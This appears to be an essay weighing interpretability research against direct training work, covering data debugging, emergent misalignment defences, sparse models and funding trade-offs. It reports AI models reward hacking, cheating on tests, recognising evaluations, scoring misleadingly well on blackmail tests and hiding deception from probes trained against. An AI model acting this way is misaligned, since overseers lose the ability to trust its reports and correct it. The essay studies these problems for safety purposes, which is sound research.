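If people have to do this kind of checking, they limit the gain from automation. Computer engineers know the relevant formula as Amdahl's law. When agents do a share p of the work k times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

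1/(1 − p + p/k).

If agents do three quarters of the work ten times as fast as people, the pace roughly triples. If they can take over only half of the work, the pace does not even double. If people need more than a third of the original time for checking, the pace cannot triple, however fast the agents are. The share of the work that agents can take over is uncertain and probably differs a great deal between projects.

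Some of the checking can be automated. Agents can plant a flaw in one model and see whether other agents find it, or switch a feature off and compare the result with a prediction. Nanda now prefers practical tests like these. He doesn't mind if the explanation behind a technique misses some nuance, as long as the technique finds hidden goals faster than rival methods do. Agents need such tests because it is hard to score well on them with an explanation that is merely plausible.

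Current agents still fail to use good evidence, as the investigator in *AuditBench* did when it missed a model's cheating on programming tests. That investigator was a small model, so a stronger one might do better. Whether people can trust the agents is a more lasting problem. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. If a company uses such a team to inspect its next model, it needs a reason to believe the team's report. Nanda hopes that careful checks on early systems will let people rely on those systems to check the next generation, but he admits this might not work.

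### Who gains more from automation?

Amodei has remarked that much interpretability research needs little computing power, which is one reason to expect it to gain on capability research. A thousand additional AI researchers could all study existing models at once, but there are not enough chips for them all to train new leading models. On the other hand, capability research may pull further ahead because its researchers have better scores to work with and can therefore leave more to agents. Anthropic leans towards the pessimistic view. It warns in its roadmap that automated AI research could make progress too fast for safety measures to keep up, and it plans to publish policy proposals on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, or else explain why it has not.

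Automation also benefits direct training work on safety. Anthropic's agents beat human researchers on a training problem, not an interpretability one. So even if automation closes the gap with capability, that is no reason to prefer interpretability to training, except for problems where the scores are suspect, as when models recognise the tests.

### What partial understanding is worth

Nanda is more pessimistic than Amodei about full understanding. When he entered the field, he thought researchers might come to understand everything important in a model. By 2025 he had concluded that this hope had not worked out.

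Nanda illustrates the difficulty of explaining a model's behavior completely with a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model looks up the fact, but the word "Jordan" alone also makes "basketball" a little more likely, as does the sport's popularity. Other processes keep the answer in English. A complete account would have to include every such influence, which Nanda compares to explaining that someone is talking 1% faster than usual because they slept half an hour less.

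Someone who values only a complete account of how a model works should therefore stop funding the search for one, no matter when powerful AI arrives. Yet Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't want the field to shrink. He used to think interpretability had a low chance of mattering enormously, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a "medium big deal".

Probes are Nanda's main example. In his team's experiments, a model that had been jailbroken into helping with a harmful request still represented the request as harmful, but that representation no longer led to a refusal. A probe can detect the representation directly, and it is cheap enough to run on every request. Cost matters because a monitor as expensive to run as Google's Gemini would double the budget Google needs for Gemini. Nanda cautioned that few people had yet had the chance to attack such probes, so nobody knew how well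 they would withstand attacks.

Even a weak check can help with some decisions. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and uses a check that detects only 30% of hidden aims and falsely flags 5% of honest models. A clean result lowers the chance only to about 7.6%, but an alarm raises it to 40%, which is reason enough to delay a release and investigate. The premise that partial progress is worth little therefore holds for certifying a model, but not for deciding which models to investigate.

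The premise also depends on there being a single deadline. AI systems were misbehaving before people considered them very capable, and researchers can still use a tool that is ready in 2029 to inspect that year's models. The critics' best answer is that by then AI systems may have designed their own successors and passed on flaws that nobody caught, which would make early detection far more valuable than late detection.

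Partial results can also go out of date. Nanda expects some findings to last, such as the tendency of models to represent concepts as directions, but he would not be surprised if a reasoning model represented deception differently from an ordinary one. Researchers therefore have to retest their tools on each generation of models. Retraining a probe on new activations takes little time, but they might have to trace a circuit again from the beginning.

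## Using interpretability to improve training

Retesting interpretability tools on every new model is easier to justify if the tools also improve the model. Some researchers now use what they find inside a network to decide how to train it, although people usually think of interpretability as a way to check models rather than change them. They use these findings to choose training data or to limit what a model learns from it, and some redesign the network so that people can understand it. Where this works, interpretability and training are successive steps in the same process. They still compete for money, so each case needs comparing with what a developer could have done without interpretability.

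### Debugging the training data

Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3, contains about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, more than anyone will read carefully. The preferred answers may differ from the rejected ones in ways nobody intended, such as having more emojis or flattery, and the model learns those differences too.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a way to forecast what a model will learn before anyone trains it. Their company, Goodfire, calls this predictive data debugging. It starts from a standard result about preference training, that the ideal new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

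old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward that the preferences imply for that answer, and β sets how closely training holds the new model to the old one. Bhalla and colleagues treat r as a sum of scores for separate concepts. Say that the preferences add 1 for a helpful answer and 0.5 for one with web links, and that β is 1. Training then favours an answer with links over an equally helpful one without them by an extra factor of e^0.5, about 1.65, whether or not the links work.

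To find such concepts, the team trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and ran both answers of every pair through it. They grouped the pairs by subject and looked for features that were active more often in the preferred answers. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which makes many features look more common, so the team subtracted the difference found in the rest of the dataset:

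Δ = (preferred − rejected, inside the group) − (preferred − rejected, outside it)

For example, flattery might appear only in the preferred answer in 30% of pairs about physics and only in the rejected answer in 10%. For other subjects, the figures might be 12% and 10%. Then Δ is (0.30 − 0.10) − (0.12 − 0.10) = 0.18, and the team would forecast that the model will learn to flatter people who ask about physics.

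The team then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. Forecasts for the whole dataset accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different features changed. Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, perhaps because each kind often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. The prompts in this test came from Dolci, and the team also used SAE features to measure the change. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that differences between preferred and rejected answers carry over into the model, but it doesn't show that a developer needs an SAE to spot them.

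Some of the forecasts were about behaviour that developers would want to prevent. Training on Dolci improved the models' general abilities but made them more willing to help with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes pairs in which a user presents such a request as fiction, the preferred answer complies and the rejected answer refuses. Other pairs rewarded praise for nonsensical ideas about physics, or links to resources on sensitive subjects, and the trained model mostly invented the links it gave. One group consisted of stories in which people relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. Goodfire's general tests for sycophancy had shown almost no change, so they would have missed the physics problem, and it is unlikely that anyone would have written a test for the fish stories.

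The work depended on a training process that outsiders can inspect and repeat. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the individual answers in Dolci and intermediate versions of its models. Ai2 explains that this allowed Goodfire's researchers to change one part of the process and compare the result with the official model. Commercial developers have this kind of access to their own models, but they seldom give it to outside researchers.

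### Repairing what the forecasts found

Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept. They could remove the examples or tokens that express it, or steer the model towards it during training so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. They could also add a prompt that asks for it during training and leave the prompt out afterwards, which researchers call inoculation prompting. Finally, they could subtract a score s for the concept from the reward:

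r′ = r − λs

In the example about links, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every answer with links brings the extra factor back from 1.65 to 1.

The team first planted a flaw by rewriting 5% of the training examples so that the answers mentioned goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and each of the four methods greatly reduced this. The team then tried to restore resistance to harmful requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Subtracting a score from the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the gain in general ability. The contrast with inoculation prompting, which needs no access to a model's internals and gave no consistent improvement, is the study's best evidence that looking inside the model helped.

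The methods were much less effective on narrow behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress the praise for bad physics, the fish stories, the invented links, and the model's ability to identify which benchmark a question came from. Only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount. The team had used a text search to remove fish stories from the preference data, yet the model still became somewhat more likely to write them. The data for an earlier stage of Olmo's training contained a larger set of such stories.

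Concepts that usually occur together are also hard to separate. When the team tried to reduce only bold text, or only tables, other kinds of formatting usually declined as well. SAE features affected the other kinds less, but reduced formatting less overall. Developers have an easy alternative here, because a program can count bold text and tables without any knowledge of the network. The team measured its results with this kind of text search.

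Disappointing results from an outside test of data filtering are another reason for caution. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports on 25,000 examples used to fine-tune an Olmo model. The researchers used probes, a language model that read each example, and variants of Goodfire's method to score how much each example probably contributed to an unwanted behaviour. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and compared the result with removing examples at random. In an earlier experiment, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, removing the examples that a probe had flagged significantly reduced an OLMo 2 model's compliance with harmful requests. That model had learned the behaviour in the same training stage that Goodfire filtered. If a model learned a behaviour earlier, as with the fish stories, removing later examples may achieve little,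 however well researchers choose them.

### Limiting what a model learns from its data

Developers can't always remove troublesome examples, because the model may need them to learn its task. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that learned to write code with hidden security flaws and then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. One suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it can happen when a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data.

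Two methods from 2025 try to prevent it by interfering with the activations during fine-tuning. Helena Casademunt and colleagues devised concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which deletes an unwanted direction. If h is the model's activation and v is the unwanted direction, with length 1, CAFT replaces h with

h − (h·v)v.

With h = (3, 2) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). CAFT sets the first number to zero whatever fine-tuning does to it, so changing that number can't help the model fit the examples, and training has to fit them in some other way. After fine-tuning, the developers use the model without the deletion.

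Runjin Chen and colleagues, in research associated with Anthropic, did the opposite with what they call persona vectors. To find one for evil behaviour, researchers ask a model the same questions under a system prompt that tells it to be evil and under one that tells it to be helpful. Another language model checks that the answers really are evil or helpful. The persona vector e is the average activation during the evil answers minus the average during the helpful ones. During fine-tuning, the researchers add it to the activations with strength α:

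h̃ = h + αe

Adding evil to a model during fine-tuning can, counterintuitively, keep the model from learning it. Suppose the bad examples are easiest to imitate when the activation along e is 3 units above normal. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they supplied those 3 units. If the researchers add those 3 units themselves, the weights don't need to change in that way, and the activation returns to normal when the researchers stop adding the vector.

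Researchers judge such a method by how often the finished model gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions and how well it learned what it was supposed to learn. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) credits CAFT with cutting emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion weights, and with a better trade-off between safety and ability than earlier methods. But each model needed its own SAEs and people to interpret the features, and nobody had tested CAFT across the study's full range of models, which went up to 671 billion weights. The paper recommends stopping the fine-tuning early, which needs no model-specific engineering. An internal signal might help to choose when to stop. In models of up to 7 billion weights, other researchers detected emergent misalignment during training by checking whether the weights were moving in a known "misaligned" direction.

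Kaczér and colleagues compared persona vectors with several ordinary training methods. Their table of results uses ticks and crosses, which translate roughly as follows:

| Method used during fine-tuning | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Still learns the narrow task | Stays coherent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
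| Adding a persona vector | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompt | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Mixing in random safe examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixing in selected safe examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A security firm could have a good reason to teach a model a narrow task such as writing insecure code. Persona vectors were very effective at preventing broad misalignment when the model learned by imitating examples, but in reinforcement learning, adding an evil trait could stop the model from learning its task at all.

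The best method overall was to mix in safe examples that a misaligned model would find unlikely. Kaczér and colleagues scored each example by

(L_mis − L_al)/(L_al + ε)

where L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on the example's answer, L_al is the loss of the aligned model, and ε is a small number that keeps very low losses from distorting the score. Ignoring ε, an answer with losses of 2.4 and 1.2 scores 1, while one with losses of 1.3 and 1.2 scores about 0.08 and is much less useful. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the model less coherent, so the team left those out. This method uses the probabilities that models assign to text and never looks at their activations.

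Plain data selection therefore beat the internal method in the most direct comparison. The persona research may still have contributed to data selection's success, because Kaczér and colleagues explain their method as choosing examples that a bad persona would fit poorly. But someone could have had that idea from the models' behaviour alone, and the scoring method adapts one published in 2010 for choosing training text.

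### A prompt instead of a vector

Inoculation prompting applies the idea behind persona vectors using a prompt instead of vectors. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025), researchers added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and left it out after training. This substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a reduction from about 20% to about 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025), points out that changing a prompt is simpler than steering a model during training.

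Inoculation prompting has a serious weakness, which is that emergent misalignment can come back when a user restores the training prompt or paraphrases it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) cites evidence of this, though it calls the method the leading defence against emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that, with the prompt restored, an inoculated model can behave worse than one that was never inoculated. The model may have learned to behave badly only when something suggests that it should, and ordinary tests wouldn't reveal this.

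Internal methods might avoid this problem, because deleting a direction during training doesn't tie the behaviour to a phrase that a user might later type, but whether they do is an open question. *Conditional misalignment* did not test steering with persona vectors, because developers don't commonly use it for commercial models. Steering could fail in a similar way if an unusual prompt pushed the activations in the direction that researchers had added during training.

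### Training networks that people can read

OpenAI researchers have tried changing training to make models easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, so that each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

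Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects which kind, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the text. Each circuit the team examined by hand took roughly one researcher-day.

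Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far instead of counting the open brackets, so two open brackets among 100 tokens produce the same average, 0.02, as one among 50. The team therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes when a list inside another list became long. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A developer who knew about this fault could probably fix it by adding longer lists to the training data.

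Making a model sparser made it easier to read but less capable, although making it larger improved both readability and ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and use, and think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models, so a company can't replace its main product with one.

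OpenAI suggests either developing more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing models. To do the second, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them, but their results are preliminary. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial share of a sparse model's remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. Making models readable may not always make training this inefficient, since the changes that made InceptionV1's neurons readable were devised by other researchers to help networks learn.

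### Goodfire at OpenAI

OpenAI is bringing interpretability researchers into its training process. On November 16, 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse the models' internals. OpenAI describes the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of them.

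The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the extra help with interpretability but argues that the programme as a whole falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI had earlier discussed acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The talks took place during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused several security breaches. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could do more good in other ways.

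The agreement is evidence that a leading developer expects interpretability to help with training, but the work has only just begun, so the agreement doesn't yet show that it does help. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) suggests what the monitoring might involve. It describes probes that detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes are meant to run in real time and on a large scale, so a developer could find bad episodes during training.

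### When training spoils the signal

A developer with such a probe will be tempted to penalise the model whenever the probe flags bad behaviour. Critics object that the probe can become unreliable once developers train against it, because training may remove the behaviour or may only hide it from the probe.

Suppose 100 training runs would each produce a deceptive model, and a probe would detect the deception in 90 of them. The developers add the probe's score to the training penalty. In 60 of those 90 runs the deception disappears, and in the other 30 it survives in a form the probe doesn't detect. The penalty has reduced the number of deceptive models from 100 to 40, but the probe now detects none of the 40, so the developers can no longer use it to tell which models are safe.

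Bhalla and colleagues saw a mild version of this. They tried to strengthen refusals of harmful requests by steering the model while it trained on the preferred answers, some of which complied with such requests. After training, the refusal steering vector had less effect, and recomputing it from the trained model only partly solved the problem. Training had apparently adjusted the weights to offset the steering. When they steered on the rejected answers instead, so that those answers changed the weights less, the vector kept more of its effect and the method worked better.

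The objection also applies to behavioural tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleadingly good scores on Anthropic's blackmail tests showed. Developers can reserve some tests or probes for checking and never train on them. They can also use an internal signal to choose the data before training, as in predictive data debugging, so that training doesn't directly push the weights towards evading the detector. The risk is greatest when developers run a probe on the activations of the model they are training and use its score directly in the reward. Even a reserved probe can lose its value if developers keep changing the training until the probe stops detecting a problem.

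### Who gains from better understanding?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël argues that interpretability research could do harm. Anyone can use published discoveries, including people who only want more powerful models, and partial understanding may give developers a false sense of control. If interpretability speeds up capability more than safety, it could do more harm than good even when it works.

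This kind of spillover has happened. In 2022 researchers designing H3, an alternative to the standard architecture for language models, tested their ideas on a toy task from interpretability research on how models continue repeated patterns. Goodfire sells its data-debugging software to anyone who trains models. Its methods can strengthen a trait as easily as weaken one, and Bhalla and colleagues used them to make a model more playful, though the model lost some ability.

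But developers already have good ways to improve capability, because they can measure it quickly and easily. Interpretability helps them most when a problem doesn't show up in their scores. In the Dolci experiments, ordinary preference training had already made the models more capable, and Goodfire mainly restored the safety they had lost. Weight-sparse training makes models less capable. So far, these examples don't suggest that interpretability improves capability more than safety.

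That could change if tools for debugging data become good enough to make every training run much more efficient. But direct training work carries the same risk, and probably more of it. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into commercial products. The worry about spillovers is therefore a reason to think carefully about what to publish, but a weak reason to move money from interpretability to training.

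### What would count as a win for interpretability

Interpretability would prove more useful than plain engineering if a team using it produced a better-behaved model than an equally skilled team without it, given the same data, computing budget and time. Neither model should lose more general ability than the other. Both teams should have to deal with flaws planted by a third team, without being told what the flaws are, and the judges should also look for bad behaviour that appears only after unusual prompts. The result would have to hold for several models.

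Interpretability methods should be compared with strong alternatives. For repairs, these include early stopping, inoculation prompts and carefully selected safe examples. For finding flaws in the data, the obvious alternative is to have a language model read all of it. Goodfire argues that the language model would have to guess what the trained model will learn, while Goodfire's own method measures this directly. *Predictive Data Debugging* supports this claim with reasoning, not a head-to-head test. Having a language model read all 260,000 pairs in Dolci would also be cheap, at about $130 if each pair has about 1,000 tokens and a small model costs 50 cents per million tokens.

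An SAE would have to find something that this reader misses. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a promising place to look. They prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists began to prefer owls too. Nothing about owls appears in the lists, so even a very careful reader has nothing to find. A tool that examines the model's internals would add something to reading the data if it could predict this change before training.

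## How much research effort interpretability should get

A tool that predicted subliminal learning would be worth having, but the next researcher might still do more good by working on something else. People who argue about funding often confuse how much a field has achieved with how much one more person would add to it.

### Average and marginal value

In a hypothetical example, six researchers work on AI safety, three on interpretability and three on training. In each field, the first person takes the most valuable project, the second takes the next best, and so on. The table shows what each person would add, in made-up units.

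| Researcher | Added by working on interpretability | Added by working on training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 7 |
| Second | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 4 |
| Fifth | 1 | 3 |
| Sixth | 1 | 2 |

The three interpretability researchers produce 21 units, an average of 7 each, and the three training researchers produce 18, an average of 6. Although interpretability has the higher average, a seventh researcher would add 4 units in training and only 1 in interpretability. Moving one of the three interpretability researchers to training would raise the total by 1 unit, since interpretability would lose 3 and training would gain 4. Moving a second would lower the total, since interpretability would lose another 6 and training would gain only 3. Moving all three would cut the total from 39 units to 27.

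The best division of researchers between interpretability and improving training directly is the one where moving anyone in either direction would lose more than it gained. Someone can therefore think highly of interpretability and still want fewer people working on it. Nobody knows how large these gains and losses are, and it is hard even to say what units to measure them in.

The example also assumes that each new person adds no more than the one before, which may be wrong for research that becomes useful only when it is nearly finished. If the fifth interpretability researcher completed a tool worth 20 units, the fourth and fifth together would add 21, compared with 7 if they worked on training, although adding only the fourth would seem wasteful. Much of the disagreement about ambitious interpretability is over which of these patterns it follows.

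### Who wants more and who wants less

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that mechanistic interpretability should get less research effort. They accept that some exploration should continue, but say its share should depend on its track record and not on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". A track record is the right sort of evidence, but it describes the average past project, so it is a good guide to the next one only if the next one is similar. They also wrote in May 2025, before Anthropic's researchers used steering to show that the company's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had missed misaligned behaviour.

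In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël objected to justifying interpretability by the number of goals it seems to help with, such as detecting deception, predicting failures and steering models. He would take each goal separately and use whatever method suits it best. Someone worried about deception, for example, could study how it arises in training and try to prevent it. If another method is better than interpretability for every goal, the number of goals it helps with is no reason to fund it.

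The argument for choosing the best method for each goal works if each goal needs its own interpretability project, but it is weaker if one tool can serve them all. A tool that did five equally important jobs 60% as well as the specialist methods would do as much good as three of those methods. If it took no more effort than one of them, it would be a better use of research time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might be such a tool for someone with many questions about the same model. It is also hard to choose the best method for a problem nobody has thought of yet.

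Charbel-Raphaël thought AI governance was the neglected area and that most technical safety research mattered less, so he didn't want people who left interpretability to work on training. He later became more optimistic about progress in interpretability, largely because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, but kept the same priorities.

Amodei wants the field to grow, hoping that people will understand AI systems "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". That deadline makes faster progress in interpretability more valuable, but also favors other safety research that could finish sooner. It therefore supports expanding interpretability only if extra people would speed it up enough.

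Gao argues specifically for the ambitious programme. The benefits Gao expects, such as knowing whether a safety method will carry over to very different AI systems, would come mostly at the end of the work. A half-finished account of a model might leave out the mechanism that matters, so Gao's argument is strongest if returns rise as the work nears completion.

Researchers with ambitious goals still need a way to tell whether they are making progress. Gao's research on sparse networks uses the size of the smallest circuit that can still do a task. This measure gives quick feedback, even without a safety application. But finding smaller circuits in sparse models wouldn't show that anyone can explain a large ordinary model.

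Cammarata gives a newer reason for optimism. If he is right that most neurons are readable, each ambitious project takes less work, and a funder who gave up on the field in 2025 because of SAEs should reconsider. But it is still unclear how neurons work in combination, which is most of what ambitious researchers want to know.

### DeepMind's change of strategy

Researchers can work for months without learning whether they are making progress, as Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping that they would turn any activation into something people could read. It improved their scores for accuracy and sparsity, but admits in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, that for the first six months it learned little about whether this hope was realistic. A perfect copy of the activations would have been wonderful, but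 nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error meant. The team learned much more from practical tests, in which simpler methods often beat SAEs. It then made SAEs a lower priority, because they didn't seem useful enough "to justify the field's levels of investment". This was a judgement about how much more to invest in SAEs, which the team still considers a powerful tool for finding things nobody was looking for.

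The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of very capable AI, which it calls a North Star, and chooses a matching proxy task. It then tries the easy methods, including prompting, steering, probes, reading the model's reasoning, and prefilling, which means forcing an answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is" and letting the model continue. It develops new methods only when these fail.

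Researchers can still explore out of curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, but then they have to show that the resulting insight makes a difference on some task. The task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do and checking. A researcher who has found nothing can extend the period once. The team also wants a stronger reason for studying very small or artificial models, because their quirks may not occur in the leading ones.

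This strategy broadens what counts as interpretability. Nanda's team used to study models' internals to understand them. It now accepts any project that either studies internals or aims to understand models, which covers three of the four boxes below.

| | Aims to understand the model | Has another aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses internals | Tracing a circuit | Steering a model during a test, or monitoring it with a probe |
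| Uses only inputs and outputs | Reading its reasoning, or prefilling its answers | Most ordinary AI development |

Direct training work belongs in the fourth box. The team puts the steering of Sonnet 4.5 in the upper-right box, because the researchers used the model's internals mainly to control it. An "interpretability" budget at DeepMind can also pay for research that doesn't examine a model's internals, such as the study of Gemini and the shutdown script, so a comparison of budgets needs to account for which boxes each one covers.

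The team recommends that more researchers take a pragmatic approach, in universities as well as companies. It argues that basic science attracts more people than its value warrants because researchers enjoy it. The team doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, and says it finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on it.

The available counts are rough. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, put the number of people in mechanistic interpretability in the hundreds. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives 30 to 60 full-time workers for the pragmatic branch. If the whole field had 200 people, the pragmatic branch would make up 15% to 30% of it. This fits the team's impression that pragmatists were a minority, but the two counts may use different definitions.

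### Anthropic's update of December 2026

Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team now puts urgent safety work ahead of decomposing models completely. The team favours research that is likely to help immediately or in 6 to 18 months (about June 2027 to June 2028). It concentrates on monitoring misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

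Lindsey's reasons include the shrinking value of models' written reasoning as evidence and a growing need to investigate AI systems that misbehave. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision, and they have to explain the answer to the public. Anthropic also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

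Part of the long-term programme continues as basic research on how models think and generalise. The team now studies models at several levels of abstraction.

One tool this research has produced is the Jacobian lens, which translates the activations in a middle layer into words that show what the model is representing there. On the sentence about Dallas, for example, a good lens should show "Texas" before the model writes "Austin". A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one layer would change if each number in an earlier layer changed slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in a text, weighting them equally, so a few noisy ones can spoil the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the activations into clusters, fitting a separate table to each, and learning how to combine them, mostly by discarding the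 clusters that give poor readings. In tests, the new version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

A lens like this doesn't explain how the model gets from Dallas to Texas, so it falls well short of the old ambition. But it could help someone monitor a model that no longer writes down its reasoning steps, and it came out of fairly open-ended research.

The two laboratories differ in how much freedom they give researchers. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's group, then five people, would take an interesting question, try everything and follow its curiosity until it understood what was happening. Lindsey found measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. Nanda's team admired the results and thought the group had good reasons for relaxing the rules, but doubted that most researchers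 could do the same.

### What the laboratories concede

Both laboratories have conceded that complete reverse-engineering should not currently be their main goal. Nanda's team accepts that, strictly speaking, it has given up on it. Commenting on the team's announcement, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for being open about the change, since most people "pivot quietly", and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. DeepMind has also conceded that elaborate methods must compete with simple ones, as critics had demanded for years.

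Neither laboratory has conceded that studying models' internals is a waste of effort. Lindsey's reasons, if anything, justify a larger team, because they concern problems that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to solve. Nanda's team wants reverse-engineering to be "one bet among many". Hendrycks correctly predicted that the most ambitious goal would fail, but the researchers who pursued it then found other uses for their skills, and some of those uses resemble the top-down methods he recommends.

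The shifts are also weak evidence about whether to prefer interpretability to training. Nanda's team asked how people who already do interpretability could have the most impact, and those people would give up years of practice by leaving the field. An experienced researcher might have 5 units of impact in interpretability and 3 in training, while a graduate student who has to learn either from the beginning might have 2 in interpretability and 3 in training. The researcher would then have more impact by staying in interpretability, and the student by working on training.

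One concern is that interpretability teams chose short-term work to please their employers. Nanda's team denies that it needed to prove its worth to Google, and points out that researchers outside the AI companies had argued for the same approach. Still, a company with a misbehaving model has urgent uses for its interpretability researchers, and those uses may not be the most valuable in the long run.

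### Breakthroughs that nobody could plan

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks that asking how research will be useful can discourage the best research. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is almost impossible to predict how the greatest ones will be used. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Requiring their plans to work within ten years would have made this even harder.

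Ngo complained more broadly that a generation of safety researchers had stopped trying to solve misalignment and settled for reducing the risk a little. He considered pragmatic interpretability another step in that direction, though a more principled one than much of the work he was criticizing.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that many people believe small steps can greatly reduce the risk. He argued that the vast majority of progress happens that way, so anyone who thinks small steps could be enough should generally prefer them. Nanda agreed, saying he doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but does expect incremental work to reduce risk in major ways. He wrote that a new paradigm might achieve even more, or researchers might waste a lot of time looking for one.

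Shah and Ngo could both be right, since most advances may be small while a few large ones account for much of the total value. But the famous cases of curiosity-driven research are a biased sample, because people remember the successes more than failures such as Newton's years of work on alchemy.

Ngo had defended interpretability in much the same way against Charbel-Raphaël, using the examples of electricity and Galileo's astronomy. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this argument would justify almost any line of research. That is a fair objection to a case that rests entirely on the history of science, but Ngo also argued that interpretability seemed the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning. Even so, he distinguished the value of the field from the value of adding another researcher to it, and thought that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

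A rough calculation shows why the record can't easily settle the matter. Let a practical project have a 60% chance of producing 1 unit of value, which makes it worth 0.6 on average. Let a basic-science project have a small chance of producing 100 units. If that chance is 1%, the project is worth 1 unit and is the better choice. If it is 0.3%, the project is worth 0.3 and is the worse one. Now imagine that 100 such projects have all failed. The probability of this is

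0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% if the chance of success is 1%, and

0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 74% if it is 0.3%.

A hundred failures in a row therefore favour the pessimist by only two to one. This weakens Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from a disappointing decade, at least against people who were always hoping for a rare success. But those people should worry too, because they could be wrong for a very long time without finding out. They need intermediate signs of progress, such as successful predictions about new models.

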